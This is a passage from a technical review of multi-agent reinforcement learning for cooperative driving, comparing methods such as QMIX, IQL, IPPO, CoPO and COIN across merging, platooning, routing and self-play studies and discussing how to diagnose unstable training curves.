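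1. Ramp cars get a higher priority score than through-lane cars. The score rises as a ramp car nears the end of its lane, and as any car gets closer to the one in front. A small random number breaks ties.
2. For the car with the highest score, the supervisor predicts whether its chosen action would lead to a collision within the next eight steps.
3. If so, it substitutes the valid action that keeps the largest safety margin.
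4. It then checks the next car, treating the actions it has already approved as fixed.

This resembles sequential decision-making, where each car responds to known choices instead of guessing them. The supervisor takes about 28 milliseconds per decision in dense traffic, and Chen and colleagues suggest running it on a roadside unit. During training, the stored experience contains the action the supervisor substituted instead of the one the policy chose, so the supervisor affects what the cars learn as well as how they drive.

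In medium traffic, the supervisor reduced the collision rate from 0.07 to zero and raised the average speed from 20.30 to 24.08 metres per second. When Chen and colleagues compare reward weights, they report the same figures as with the supervisor for a collision weight of 200. The supervisor was therefore probably active in that comparison too, so it probably explains part of the reward's apparent effect on safety.

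Mu and colleagues limit lane changes with three rules. A car may change lanes only if it would be more than 2.5 seconds from a collision with any vehicle in the new lane. If two automated cars want the same gap, an arbiter gives it to the one farther ahead, and the other must wait for the next decision. The third rule cancels lane changes that would neither help form a platoon nor improve speed or spacing. None of the three learners had a collision, which Mu and colleagues credit partly to the rules.

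The CNN-QMIX experiments allow an estimate of what learning added, because the Greedy rule ran with the same safety check and arbiter. CNN-QMIX put 7 to 12 percentage points more of its cars in platoons than the Greedy rule did. With only three automated cars on the road, the 7-point gain amounts to about a fifth of a car. The rule against unhelpful lane changes applied only to the learners, but it did not create their advantage. With half the traffic automated, CNN-QMIX reached a platoon rate of 0.88 without that rule and 0.89 with it.

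In one example, three automated cars start in separate lanes. Under Greedy, the car in the middle lane joins the one in lane 1, leaving the third car on its own. Under CNN-QMIX, the two outer cars both move to the middle lane and form a platoon of three. The arbiter can prevent collisions during such a manoeuvre but can't initiate it.

*CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a planner. At each decision, the planner keeps the cars' paths fixed and finds a combination of accelerations that no car could improve on alone, according to its model of the cars' preferences. A MAPPO policy then proposes changes to the accelerations, timing and paths. The system simulates both proposals a short way ahead and uses the policy's only if it is feasible and sufficiently useful. Training concentrates on situations that the planner fails to resolve or resolves slowly.

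This design reduces the exploration problem because the cars start from a coordinated plan. It also makes learning's contribution easier to measure. Across merges, roundabouts and crossings, the full system raised the success rate by 2.1 to 27.1 percentage points over the planner alone and reduced delay by 7.3% to 27.3%, with no collisions. Some of the gain comes from the selection step, which can reject the learner's bad proposals.

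Lifshits and colleagues excluded methods that relied on added safety modules, and the QMIX variant they tested crashed in 31 of 100 test episodes. This result may be closer to what a briefly trained learner achieves when no rule resolves conflicts. With Guo and colleagues' QMIX, in contrast, cars had to brake whenever they came too close to another vehicle.

### Which methods have met on the same road

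The table summarises the main lane-level experiments with fully specified set-ups.

| Study | Task and simulator | Learning cars | Reward | Methods compared | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Merging, highway-env | 1–6 | Neighbourhood or global | Actor-critics, PPO with shared network, planner | 3 |
| Ta and colleagues | Merging, highway-env | 2–6 | Team | MAPPO, IPPO, actor-critic | 3 |
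| Zhou and colleagues | Lane changing, highway-env | 1–6 | Neighbourhood or global | Independent DQN, MAPPO, other actor-critics | 2 |
| Mu and colleagues | Platooning, own simulator | 3–12 | Team | QMIX, VDN, two rules | 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | Crossing, SUMO | 8 | Team | Two versions of QMIX, single-agent PPO | 3 |
| Lifshits and colleagues | Crossing, highway-env | 3 | Individual; lowest car's reward for the planner | MAPS, QMIX variant, MADDPG variant | 1 |

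None of these six studies compares IQL with QMIX, and neither does the study by Wang, Xu and Wu or the one by Yu, Wang and colleagues, so none of them covers IQL, QMIX and MAPPO together. Han and colleagues' four-lane experiment does include all three families. *URB* (2025) also runs all three, but it tests which routes cars choose through a city, not how they drive.

*Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly compared IQL and QMIX on a different traffic problem, assigning electric cars to chargers in simulated city traffic. Over five seeds, QMIX accepted 94.0% of requests and IQL 72.4%. QMIX's average reward per decision was 0.776, against 0.578 for IQL. Cars travelled one to five seconds longer under QMIX because it accepted requests from farther away.

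The reported p-value of 0.0625 is the lowest that this test can give with five pairs of runs, so QMIX must have won with every seed. The result is good evidence for QMIX at assigning chargers, even though the p-value looks weak. However, that task doesn't involve two cars that may collide if they both act at once.

All the learned driving results come from simulation, where human drivers are much easier to predict than on a road. Chen and colleagues' supervisor predicts the simulated drivers with the same formulas that control them, apart from 5% random noise. Even so, collisions returned in dense traffic when the supervisor looked ten or more steps ahead, because prediction errors accumulated. The lane-changing formula doesn't account for the end of the ramp, so simulated drivers sometimes wait there unnecessarily. In Lifshits and colleagues' crossing, the two background cars keep a constant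 speed whatever the other cars do.

Small test samples also limit claims about safety. Chen and colleagues tested each method with three seeds for 30 episodes. If that means 90 episodes in total, a method that had no collisions in testing could still have a true collision rate of about 3%.

Mu and colleagues tested robustness by making the simulated human drivers up to 10% more or less aggressive than in training. The platoon rate, speed and road capacity all changed by less than 5%. But the drivers still followed the same formulas, so the test doesn't cover a person who brakes without warning or refuses to let anyone in.

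## What happens when each vehicle has its own destination and reward?

Mu and colleagues' platooning cars all earned the same reward, so whatever helped one car helped them all. Cars on an ordinary road belong to different people and have different destinations. None of them gains from a crash, but when two meet at a junction, each benefits from going first. QMIX needs a team reward, so it can't represent these separate interests, whereas independent Q-learning and PPO can. This difference affects what the cars learn and how fairly anyone can compare the methods.

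### The junction with two rewards

Suppose the two cars in the right-of-way game split the team reward. The car that goes first earns 6, the one that waits earns 2, and a crash costs each car 5. The totals are the same as before:

| Car 1's reward, car 2's reward | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −5, −5 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the partner goes with probability $p$, a car's expected reward is $6 - 11p$ for Go and $2p$ for Yield, so Go is better whenever $p$ is below 6/13, or about 0.46. With the team reward, the threshold was 0.31. Two identical cars that share one PPO policy therefore settle on going 46% of the time instead of 31%. They crash in about 21% of meetings, up from 9%, and their combined reward falls from 2.46 to 1.85.

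Separate rewards make credit assignment easier. In the ten-car model, rewarding each car only for its own contribution removes the noise from the other nine, so each car learns as quickly as it would alone.

A summed reward has the opposite problem. Suppose that holding a ramp car back indefinitely raises the through-lane cars' combined reward by 10 and lowers the ramp car's by 6. The total rises by 4, so cars trained on it learn to leave the ramp car waiting. An operator running all the cars as one fleet might accept that, but the ramp car's passenger would not.

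### A reward that counts the neighbours

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, looked for a balance between the two. In their method, CoPO, each car learns from

$$r^C_i = \cos(\phi)\, r_i + \sin(\phi)\, r^N_i$$

where $r_i$ is the car's own reward and $r^N_i$ is the average reward of all cars within a set radius, itself included. The angle $\phi$ sets the weight of the neighbours. At 0° only the car's own reward counts, and at 90° only the neighbourhood average does. If yielding costs a car 1 point and earns each of two neighbours 2, the average over the three cars rises by 1. The car's mixed reward for yielding is then $\sin\phi - \cos\phi$, which is positive only above 45°.

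In a preliminary test on a simple roundabout, the largest share of cars arrived when the angle was between the extremes. CoPO learns the angle, so the designer doesn't have to search for it. Each car draws its angle $\phi$ from a bell-shaped distribution, and the trainer updates the policies with the mixed reward. The trainer then estimates how a small change in the distribution would have changed the average reward of all cars, and shifts the distribution to raise that average.

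Peng and colleagues tested CoPO in five MetaDrive scenes with eight seeds. They did not test QMIX, which compares a short list of actions, because the cars control steering and throttle continuously. The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their destinations. In the "neighbour critic" column, the critic also receives the average state and action of the cars within 10 metres.

| Scene | Cars at the start | Independent PPO | PPO with neighbour critic | PPO on neighbourhood reward only | CoPO |
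|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 30 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 40 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
| Parking lot | 10 | 61.1 | 54.0 | 6.3 | 65.0 |

Independent PPO beat the version with the neighbour critic in four scenes and lost at the intersection. If the reported deviations measure variation between seeds, every gap except the tollgate's is more than twice its standard error, so the loss and the three wins outside the tollgate are probably not due to chance.

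When Peng and colleagues trained independent PPO directly on the average reward of all cars, no car reached its destination in any scene. They think the learner could not connect one car's behaviour with an average over all of them. With 40 cars, a car's own progress makes up only a fortieth of its reward. That small share can't be the only cause, because training also failed with the parking lot's 10 cars. A car that stands still collects nearly the same average as one that drives, so the cars may also have learned to let the others do the driving. The same average reward worked well for adjusting $\phi$, perhaps because the trainer then has only two numbers to set, the centre and the spread of the distribution. The failure is weak evidence about QMIX, whose mixing network is designed to divide a shared reward.

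At the intersection, the share of cars that reached their destinations was 18 percentage points higher with CoPO than with independent PPO. CoPO's critics receive only each car's own observation, so the gain came from the changed reward, not from giving the critics more information. Cars trained by the other methods tended to rush into the middle of the junction and block it, while CoPO's cars yielded more often.

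### Why the neighbour critic was unstable

Peng and colleagues suspect that a critic with extra information becomes unstable because a car's neighbours keep changing. For example, if three cars within 10 metres drive at 10, 10 and 1 metres per second, their average speed is 7. When the slow car moves just outside the radius, the average jumps to 10. The critic's estimate may jump too, adding noise to the advantage, although the car's own expected future reward has hardly changed.

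Two of the paper's experiments fit this account. At the roundabout, a critic that received a list of the four nearest cars was less stable than one that received an average, and a list changes more abruptly when one car replaces another. Adding a central critic to CoPO also lowered its success rate and made training unstable in some scenes. But no experiment held the neighbours fixed, so the explanation remains a guess. The result is also limited to critics that receive information only about nearby cars. A MAPPO critic with a summary of the whole road would still receive information about cars more than 10 metres away, though it would still have to handle cars entering and leaving the scene.

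### An independent learner with Q-values

*COIN* adds a comparison that CoPO lacked, an independent learner that uses Q-values and a replay buffer. This learner, ITD3, is an independent version of TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a critic much as a DQN trains its network. Since a car can't compare every possible steering angle, a second network learns to output the action with the highest value under the critic. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target, which limits overestimation. In ITD3, the critics receive one car's observation, action and reward, and all cars share the networks.

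The researchers trained every method with eight seeds and ran 20 test episodes per trained policy. Each cell gives the percentage of cars that arrived, then the percentage that collided with another car.

| Method | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 70.0 / 18.0 | 67.0 / 10.5 | 71.5 / 11.1 |
| PPO with neighbour critic | 70.0 / 19.1 | 67.0 / 13.3 | 66.7 / 14.9 |
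| PPO with critic that sees all cars | 65.7 / 24.4 | 71.6 / 20.2 | 70.1 / 14.2 |
| CoPO | 75.2 / 16.4 | 69.0 / 11.8 | 70.6 / 10.6 |
| ITD3 | 72.7 / 21.8 | 81.1 / 12.1 | 87.9 / 6.6 |
| COIN | 88.8 / 3.9 | 90.7 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 1.6 |

ITD3 got more cars to their destinations than any of the PPO methods with a central critic in all three scenarios. At the bottleneck, it beat independent PPO by 16 points and had fewer collisions. At the intersection, where the order of crossing matters most, its lead over independent PPO shrank to under 3 points and it had more collisions. Its advantage may therefore come from better driving rather than better yielding.

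The amount of training data may also explain part of its lead. Every method trained for roughly a million simulator steps, which suits a method that reuses old experience. But in the 2020 benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, the PPO methods received ten times as many steps as the Q-learners and won the warehouse tasks easily. Each comparison may partly reflect the number of training steps the researchers chose.

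CoPO's earlier finding about central critics only partly held up. The neighbour critic again did worse than independent PPO at the bottleneck, but the two performed about the same at the intersection and the roundabout. Independent PPO scored nearly 10 points higher at the intersection than in Peng and colleagues' runs, although both studies used the same code base. Differences of 5 or 10 points between methods in these scenes are therefore somewhat doubtful, even with eight seeds.

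COIN's lead is much larger. Its central critic has a module that learns to predict how another car will affect this car's next observation and reward, and an attention network that weighs all the cars against one another. With a plainer central critic that lacked both modules, COIN's success rate fell to 67.6% at the intersection and 80.1% at the roundabout, slightly below ITD3's, so centralised training helped only when the critic had a way to identify which cars mattered.

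COIN's lead is wide enough to be convincing, but the paper's p-values, which are below $10^{-14}$, must come from counting all 160 test episodes as separate samples. Episodes driven by the same trained policy are not independent evidence about a training method, and each method had only eight policies.

### Choosing routes instead of lanes

*URB* tests IQL, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO on a different problem, in which each car picks one of four routes through a town before it sets off. Each car knows which routes the earlier cars chose. Simulated human drivers first learn their routes over 200 days. Then 40% of them become automated cars, which train for 6,000 episodes while the remaining humans keep their habits. The table gives the automated cars' mean travel time in minutes, from the best of three runs.

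| | Reward | St. Arnoult (222 drivers) | Provins (523) | Ingolstadt (1,035) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, before automation | – | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Random route | – | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Fastest route on an empty road | – | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| IQL | own travel time | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| IPPO | own travel time | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | group travel time | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
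| QMIX | group travel time | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |

IQL and MAPPO ended close to random choice everywhere. QMIX beat the human baseline only in St. Arnoult, in two of three runs, and did worse than random choice in Provins, where IPPO was the best of the four algorithms. None of them did as well as sending every automated car down the route that would be fastest on an empty road.

QMIX's one win is also less convincing than it looks. The margin is under two seconds, and the baseline is the average for all drivers, not just the 40% who later became automated. Mean travel time for all drivers in St. Arnoult, human and automated, rose from 3.15 to 3.20 minutes. Reporting the best of three runs also favours erratic methods, and QMIX's travel times jumped abruptly during training.

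The reward column shows a bigger problem for the comparison. IQL and IPPO learned from each car's own travel time, while QMIX and MAPPO learned from the group's, so the gap between IQL and QMIX in Ingolstadt could come from the mixing network, the shared reward or both. The two rewards also set different goals. Once drivers have settled on routes that nobody can improve alone, a car that minimises its own time can at best match the others, whereas a fleet that minimises its total time might do better by spreading out. But a shared reward is noisier. In the credit-assignment model, a car in Ingolstadt's fleet of 414 would need to try each route about 13,000 times to detect a difference that a car in a team of two could detect in 32 tries, and training lasted 6,000 episodes.

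The methods can be compared fairly only when they use the same reward. With individual rewards, IPPO beat IQL in all three towns, by five to nine seconds per trip. With the group reward, QMIX beat MAPPO in two towns and lost in the third. IPPO's lead over IQL suggests that Q-learning is a weakness, since both methods are independent, but the margins are small and there were only three runs.

QMIX's abrupt jumps are harder to explain. The benchmark's researchers suggest that a small shift in the mixing weights can change which joint action ranks highest, and many cars then change route at once. They also link the jumps partly to overestimated Q-values, but that explanation fits less well. A car makes one decision per episode, so its target should be just the reward, with no estimate of later value to inflate it.

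Two later papers on collective routing focus on the reward. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning routing games* (2025) argues that cars need some regard for others to find the best solutions. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) extends the argument to roads shared with human drivers.

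### Independent learning at very large scale

The strongest evidence that independent learners can drive together comes from self-play, in which every road user in the simulator runs the same policy while it learns. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained one policy with PPO in a simulator called Gigaflow. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, also trained one policy with PPO, using nine-second scenes recorded from real traffic.

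| | Cornelisse and colleagues | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning road users per scene | up to 64 | up to 150 |
| Training experience | 2 billion decisions, about 6 years of driving | over 1 trillion decisions, about 9,500 years |
| Computing | one GPU for a day | eight GPUs for under 10 days |
| Reward | own: goal, collisions, leaving the road | own: the same, plus comfort, lane keeping and traffic lights |
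| Critic's view | the car's own, within 50 metres | the car's own, up to 20 road users within 200 metres |

Neither study uses a centralised critic. In Gigaflow, the critic is a separate network with nearly the same design as the policy and the same kind of local observation. In the smaller study, the policy and the critic are two output layers on one network. Both studies therefore use IPPO with parameter sharing, and they train on far more data than any of the road studies described so far.

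Cornelisse and colleagues report that in 10,000 scenes not used in training, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding cars that started almost at their goals, 99.4% arrived and 0.5% collided. About 9% of scenes still had at least one failure, and the collisions clustered at intersections, on fast highways and in crowds, where one car has to let another pass. Coordination thus remained a weak point even when basic driving was nearly solved.

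Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured how much experience such coordination takes. In one test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes into one:

- After 100 million decisions, the cars left their lanes and crashed.
- After 1 billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through.
- After 5 billion, merging had emerged, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed.
- After 100 billion, all cars merged reliably.

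A harder test, with three streams of traffic and no lights, took a trillion. CoPO trained at most a few dozen cars for about a million simulator steps, or tens of millions of decisions, which is less than the first point on the list. Gigaflow's numbers don't apply directly to CoPO, because the tasks differ and Gigaflow's cars also had to learn to find their way across whole towns. Still, some of the coordination failures reported in small studies may be due to too little training.

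With settings that put safety first, the fully trained cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the trained cars shared the road only with copies of themselves. In tests against recorded and rule-based traffic, the same policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that five of these were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

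Varied driving behaviour and filtered training data probably helped the independent learners cope with changing partners. Each car draws random weights for the parts of its reward, so some drive cautiously and a few run red lights, and no car can observe another's weights. Up to 5% of cars sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. A car that always expects its partner to yield does badly in such traffic. The trainer also discards about 80% of the data, keeping the decisions that turned out clearly better or worse than the critic expected, so that uneventful driving doesn't crowd out rare encounters. Neither study tested a centralised critic, so the results show that independent PPO can succeed, but not that it is the best choice.

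*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a smaller attempt to build on these ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Its cars drove through the constructed intersections without collisions but fell short of Gigaflow on the standard tests, probably in part because they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that are effective but incompatible with people's. With 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate of at-fault collisions with rule-based traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. With 50,000 maps and no human data, the rate was 3.8%.

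### Independence or Q-learning?

When each car has its own goal, independent learning alone does not explain poor coordination. Independent PPO learned to merge reliably once it had enough experience, and critics with a wider view helped in some small studies and hurt in others. At CoPO's intersection, the cars' lack of a reason to yield mattered more than their lack of information. A better reward gave them a reason while every critic stayed local.

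Q-values and old data don't explain IQL's weaker results on their own either, because ITD3 uses both and beat independent PPO (IPPO) in all three scenes. ITD3's policy network changes a car's behaviour in small steps, whereas a DQN's preferred action can flip when two estimates cross, which drove the cycle between gridlock and crashes in the right-of-way game. IQL also consistently lost to IPPO in route choice with the same selfish reward, which fits this explanation. The most likely cause is therefore the combination of independent learning with abrupt, greedy switching, but the evidence is indirect because ITD3 and IQL have not been compared on the same road and their action types differ.

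A cleaner test would run IQL, IPPO and MAPPO on both the selfish and the group reward in the same town, and QMIX on the group reward only. Adding an IQL variant that switches actions gradually, for example through Boltzmann exploration, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from greedy action selection.

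## What do training curves reveal about these failures?

Researchers in cooperative driving often diagnose a failed method from its training curve. A curve can show that something went wrong and roughly when. But different faults can produce the same shape, and smoothing or averaging can hide a fault completely.

### What goes into the line

A training curve plots the return, the total reward of an episode, against the amount of training. The cars are still exploring during training, so the return reflects random actions as well as learned ones. Suppose car 1 in the right-of-way game has settled on going and car 2 on yielding. The team averages 3.1 per meeting when each car explores half the time, 6.8 when each explores 10% of the time, and 8 when neither explores. The curve therefore climbs as exploration falls, although neither car's preference changes. Separate test episodes with exploration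 switched off measure only the learned actions.

Smoothing a training curve can hide swings in return. Two cars that switch together between gridlock and crashes earn about 0.7 per decision in one phase and −8.3 in the other. If each phase lasts 100 episodes, a moving average over 200 episodes is a flat line at −3.8, as if the method had settled on a poor result. Averaging over seeds also hides the swings when they happen at different times in different runs. It can also give a return that no run earned. If four of five runs find the convention and the fifth stays gridlocked, the mean is 5.6.

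Q-learners' curves still need some smoothing because their scores jump between neighbouring tests, which makes a DQN's final-checkpoint score partly luck. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained two DQN variants on two tasks with 50 seeds each and tested every run at 501 checkpoints. Over the last 20 checkpoints, a typical seed's return had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the variant and task. For the paper's own method, it was at most 0.6.

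A logarithmic horizontal axis makes steady swings in a training curve seem to speed up. It gives episodes 1,000 to 2,000 as much room as episodes 10,000 to 20,000, so a swing that always takes 1,000 episodes is 14 times narrower at episode 20,000 than at episode 1,000.

### The four-lane road, looked at closely

Han and colleagues used a logarithmic axis of this kind. They simulated a 250-metre, four-lane road in SUMO, with a speed limit of 25 metres per second. Each episode lasts 18 seconds, with a decision every 0.1 seconds. Every car has a goal (straight on, left or right) and must reach a lane that suits it. The automated share of traffic runs from 25% to 100%, and there are three reward designs:

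- The general reward pays for speed and for reaching the right lane, and penalises collisions and frequent lane changes.
- The centred reward is the same signal minus its average.
- The differentiated reward, their own proposal, pays for movement towards the goal instead of for the position itself.

Three rewards, three algorithms and four shares of automated vehicles give 36 curves. The differentiated reward has its own vertical axis, so the height of its curves and the size of their swings can't be compared by eye with those of the other two rewards. Centring also shifts a curve without any change in the driving, because subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers the total for 180 decisions by 90.

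Han and colleagues call independent Q-learning the "likely" reason for MADQN's fluctuating curves, but their set-up suggests other candidates.

Traffic is thin, with only about five cars entering the road during an episode at 250 vehicles per lane per hour. If a quarter of them are automated, at most one automated car enters in 64% of episodes, not counting any already on the road. An automated car in such an episode has hardly any partners to destabilise its learning, and much of the variation in its return comes from which cars enter. Thin traffic matters far less when all the cars are automated.

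A decision that lasts 0.1 seconds also changes very little. Han and colleagues designed their differentiated reward because steady traffic makes it hard for a learner to tell good actions from bad ones. A single Q-learner on an ordinary road would have the same trouble. But MADQN also fluctuated under that reward, so this difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the fluctuations.

Stale data seems a less likely cause of these failures than the buffer's size suggests. If the buffer of 100,000 entries stores one entry per time step, it holds about 550 episodes, and training ran for more than 20,000. Records from the early, random phase would have been replaced long before training ended, though records from a few hundred episodes back could still mislead the agents.

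Only QMIX has a results table. It gives the share of automated cars that reached a suitable lane, and the average speed of all traffic:

| Automated share | Success, general reward | Success, centred | Success, differentiated | Speed, general (m/s) | Speed, differentiated (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49% | 61% | 96% | 7.95 | 11.46 |
| 50% | 36% | 69% | 97% | 1.78 | 12.06 |
| 70% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 0.16 | 12.01 |
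| 100% | 30% | 63% | 89% | 0.84 | 16.79 |

With fully automated traffic, changing only the reward raised QMIX's success rate from 30% to 89%. The success rates under the general reward overstate how well the cars drove. A car that starts in a random lane and never leaves it succeeds a third of the time, because two of the four lanes suit a car going straight on and one suits each turn. When at least half the vehicles were automated, QMIX's cars did about that well while nearly standing still. At 0.84 metres per second, a car covers 15 metres in an episode.

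A method with central training also failed badly under a poor reward. Han and colleagues left MADQN out of the table because its curves were unstable, so the table doesn't show whether it drove worse than QMIX. They also left out MAPPO because its centred-reward curve deviated substantially after 20,000 episodes at three of the four automated shares. They don't report the number of seeds, so we can't distinguish swings within one run from differences between runs.

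### Five shapes and their possible causes

*Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026) is more careful with a similar curve. Its second training stage rose and fell, and the paper names three possible reasons, then adds that the curves alone don't identify which one is responsible. The same caution applies to cars:

| Shape | Causes that involve the partners | Causes that don't |
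|---|---|---|
| Repeated swings | Cars switch in step, as in the right-of-way cycle; stale records of partners | Forgotten collisions; ordinary instability of deep Q-learning |
| Early flat plateau | Relative overgeneralisation; lazy agents | A reward that makes standing still safe; rare rewards; a smoothed-over cycle |
| Late collapse | A convention breaks when one partner changes | Forgetting; overestimated Q-values; a badly set learning rate |
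| Sudden jumps | Many cars change their choice at once, as in QMIX's route choices in *URB* | Two nearly equal Q-values swap places |
| Wide spread between seeds | Runs settle on different conventions, some poor | Starting weights; luck of the traffic; too few test episodes |

Training reward can fluctuate even when only one agent is learning. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained one DQN car to brake for a pedestrian who moved at random and did not learn. The car's reward kept fluctuating and never converged. Collisions were rare, so the replay buffer held few records of them, and most training batches contained none. Chae and colleagues then stored collisions in a separate memory and added 10 of them to every batch of 32 ordinary records, and the reward settled after about 2,000 episodes.

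*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes a cycle in which a DQN learns to avoid a disaster, so disasters stop entering its replay buffer. Once the old records drop out, nothing in the data discourages the dangerous action, so the agent tries it again and the cycle can repeat. On a driving curve, this would look much like the cycle between gridlock and crashes, and it could easily happen with a 550-episode buffer.

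A lone DQN also changes its preferred actions far more often than most practitioners expect. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changed while DQN-type agents learned Atari games. A single update changed it in about 10% of all situations, and still in around 5% late in training, when scores had levelled off. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

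In a team, this churn also affects the other agents. If the 10% figure carried over to cars and each car had its own network, at least one of a car's five partners would change its preferred action in a given situation after 41% of updates. Some of the non-stationarity each car faces would then be ordinary DQN instability in its partners.

Late collapses have the most possible causes. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) trained a single agent on an obstacle course and tested it from a slightly shifted starting point. The agent learned the course early and later forgot it, probably because falling exploration narrowed the data to one familiar route. Foerster and colleagues saw a similar late drop in independent learners that had no replay buffer and no memory. They gave much the same explanation, that once exploration was low, the network fitted only its usual behaviour and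 its values for everything else went out of date.

*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) reports that one brief spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while TD3 and another method that reuses old data held up. Growing overestimates may explain QMIX's failures, since Pan and colleagues found that its team value in a pursuit task kept growing without bound. In Mu and colleagues' platooning work, normalisation cured the late collapse, which suggests that the cause was the neural network rather than the other vehicles.

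### Checks that separate the causes

Freezing the partners is the most direct way to check whether the swings depend on other cars learning. The researcher saves every car's network while the curve is swinging, then continues to train one car and holds the others at their saved policies. If the cars share one network, the partners use a frozen copy of it. If the swings continue, the car's own Q-learning is enough to produce them. If they stop, the other cars' learning was needed to produce them. Schaul and colleagues did something similar with a single agent, using a fixed, competent policy to generate all the data from a certain point on. The agent's own policy kept churning at much the same rate, which ruled out changing data as the main cause. Replacing the deep network with a linear one cut the churn sharply.

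Shortening the replay buffer reduces stale data but also removes variety. Foerster and colleagues' fingerprints label each record with its stage of training, which keeps the variety and changes only what the network can infer about its partners.

If fingerprints make no difference, however, either the stale data did no harm or the network had already adjusted for it using information in its memory about the data's age. Foerster and colleagues trained a simple linear model to predict the exploration rate from a recurrent network's memory, and it did reasonably well even when the network had never received a fingerprint. A linear model of this kind can help distinguish between the two explanations.

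To detect overestimation, researchers compare predicted values with what the cars then earned:

$$\delta = \hat{Q}(h_t, a_t) - \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

*QVMix and QVMix-Max* (2020) compared predicted returns with actual returns for every state visited in test episodes, and found that QMIX's predictions were too high. *QSIM* (2026) plotted the error during training on StarCraft maps, where QMIX developed a large positive bias. An upper limit on the return can sometimes reveal overestimation without any test. If no decision can earn more than 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return over 100 decisions can't exceed 63.4, so a prediction of 90 must be too high.

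Part of the error in VDN and QMIX comes from team size. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* proves that the overestimate in the team target lies between $lN$ and $LN$ times one agent's overestimate, where $N$ is the number of agents and $l$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest sensitivities of the mixing function. If six cars each overestimate by 1.16 and the sensitivities range from 0.05 to 0.9, the team target is too high by between 0.3 and 6.3, before discounting.

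An independent learner's Q-values reflect its partners' exploration during training, so partners should explore at the same rate when those values are compared with test returns. In the right-of-way game, Go is worth 7.1 against a yielding partner that explores 10% of the time, but it returns 8 in a test without exploration. The car then seems to underestimate Go, although its estimate was correct for the partner it trained with.

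When scores differ widely between seeds, pairing cars from different runs shows whether they learned different conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) calls this test cross-play. If the conventions clash, as with the left-first and right-first cars, the score falls sharply. If the score holds, the seeds probably differ in driving skill.

Low cross-play scores are not specific to independent learning. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) tested IPPO, IQL, MAPPO, QMIX and VDN, and teams that had trained together did better overall than teams mixed across seeds. Driving may suffer less from mixing than other tasks. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired policies from five seeds after transferring them between Boston and Singapore, and the mixed groups did almost as well as the matched ones. Traffic rules and lane markings probably settle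 much of what cars would otherwise have to agree on.

Adding VDN and IPPO as controls separates independent learning from Q-learning:

| IQL | VDN | IPPO | Most likely source of the swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| swings | steady | swings | independent learning |
| swings | swings | steady | Q-learning |
| swings | steady | steady | the two combined |
| swings | swings | swings | the reward, the traffic or the settings |

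Han and colleagues used most of this design, with QMIX in place of VDN. They report no instability for QMIX like MADQN's, which is evidence against Q-learning alone being the cause. Because they didn't include IPPO, we can't tell from their curves whether the cause is independent learning in general or its combination with Q-values. The controls work only if every method has the same reward, a fair amount of data and equally careful tuning.

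### When the baseline differs in too many ways

*Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* seems to offer the clean comparison that road studies lack. The agents are six charging stations that accept or reject cars, and QMIX's reward per decision was 0.198 higher than IQL's. The paper attributes IQL's slow, irregular training curves to stations learning separately while affecting one another.

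But its IQL is a table with 1,152 states per station, while its QMIX uses neural networks with shared weights. The discount factors also differ (0.95 against 0.99). With a constant learning rate of 0.15, the table's estimates never stop fluctuating. Even in a stationary problem, their standard deviation stays at about 28% of the reward's.

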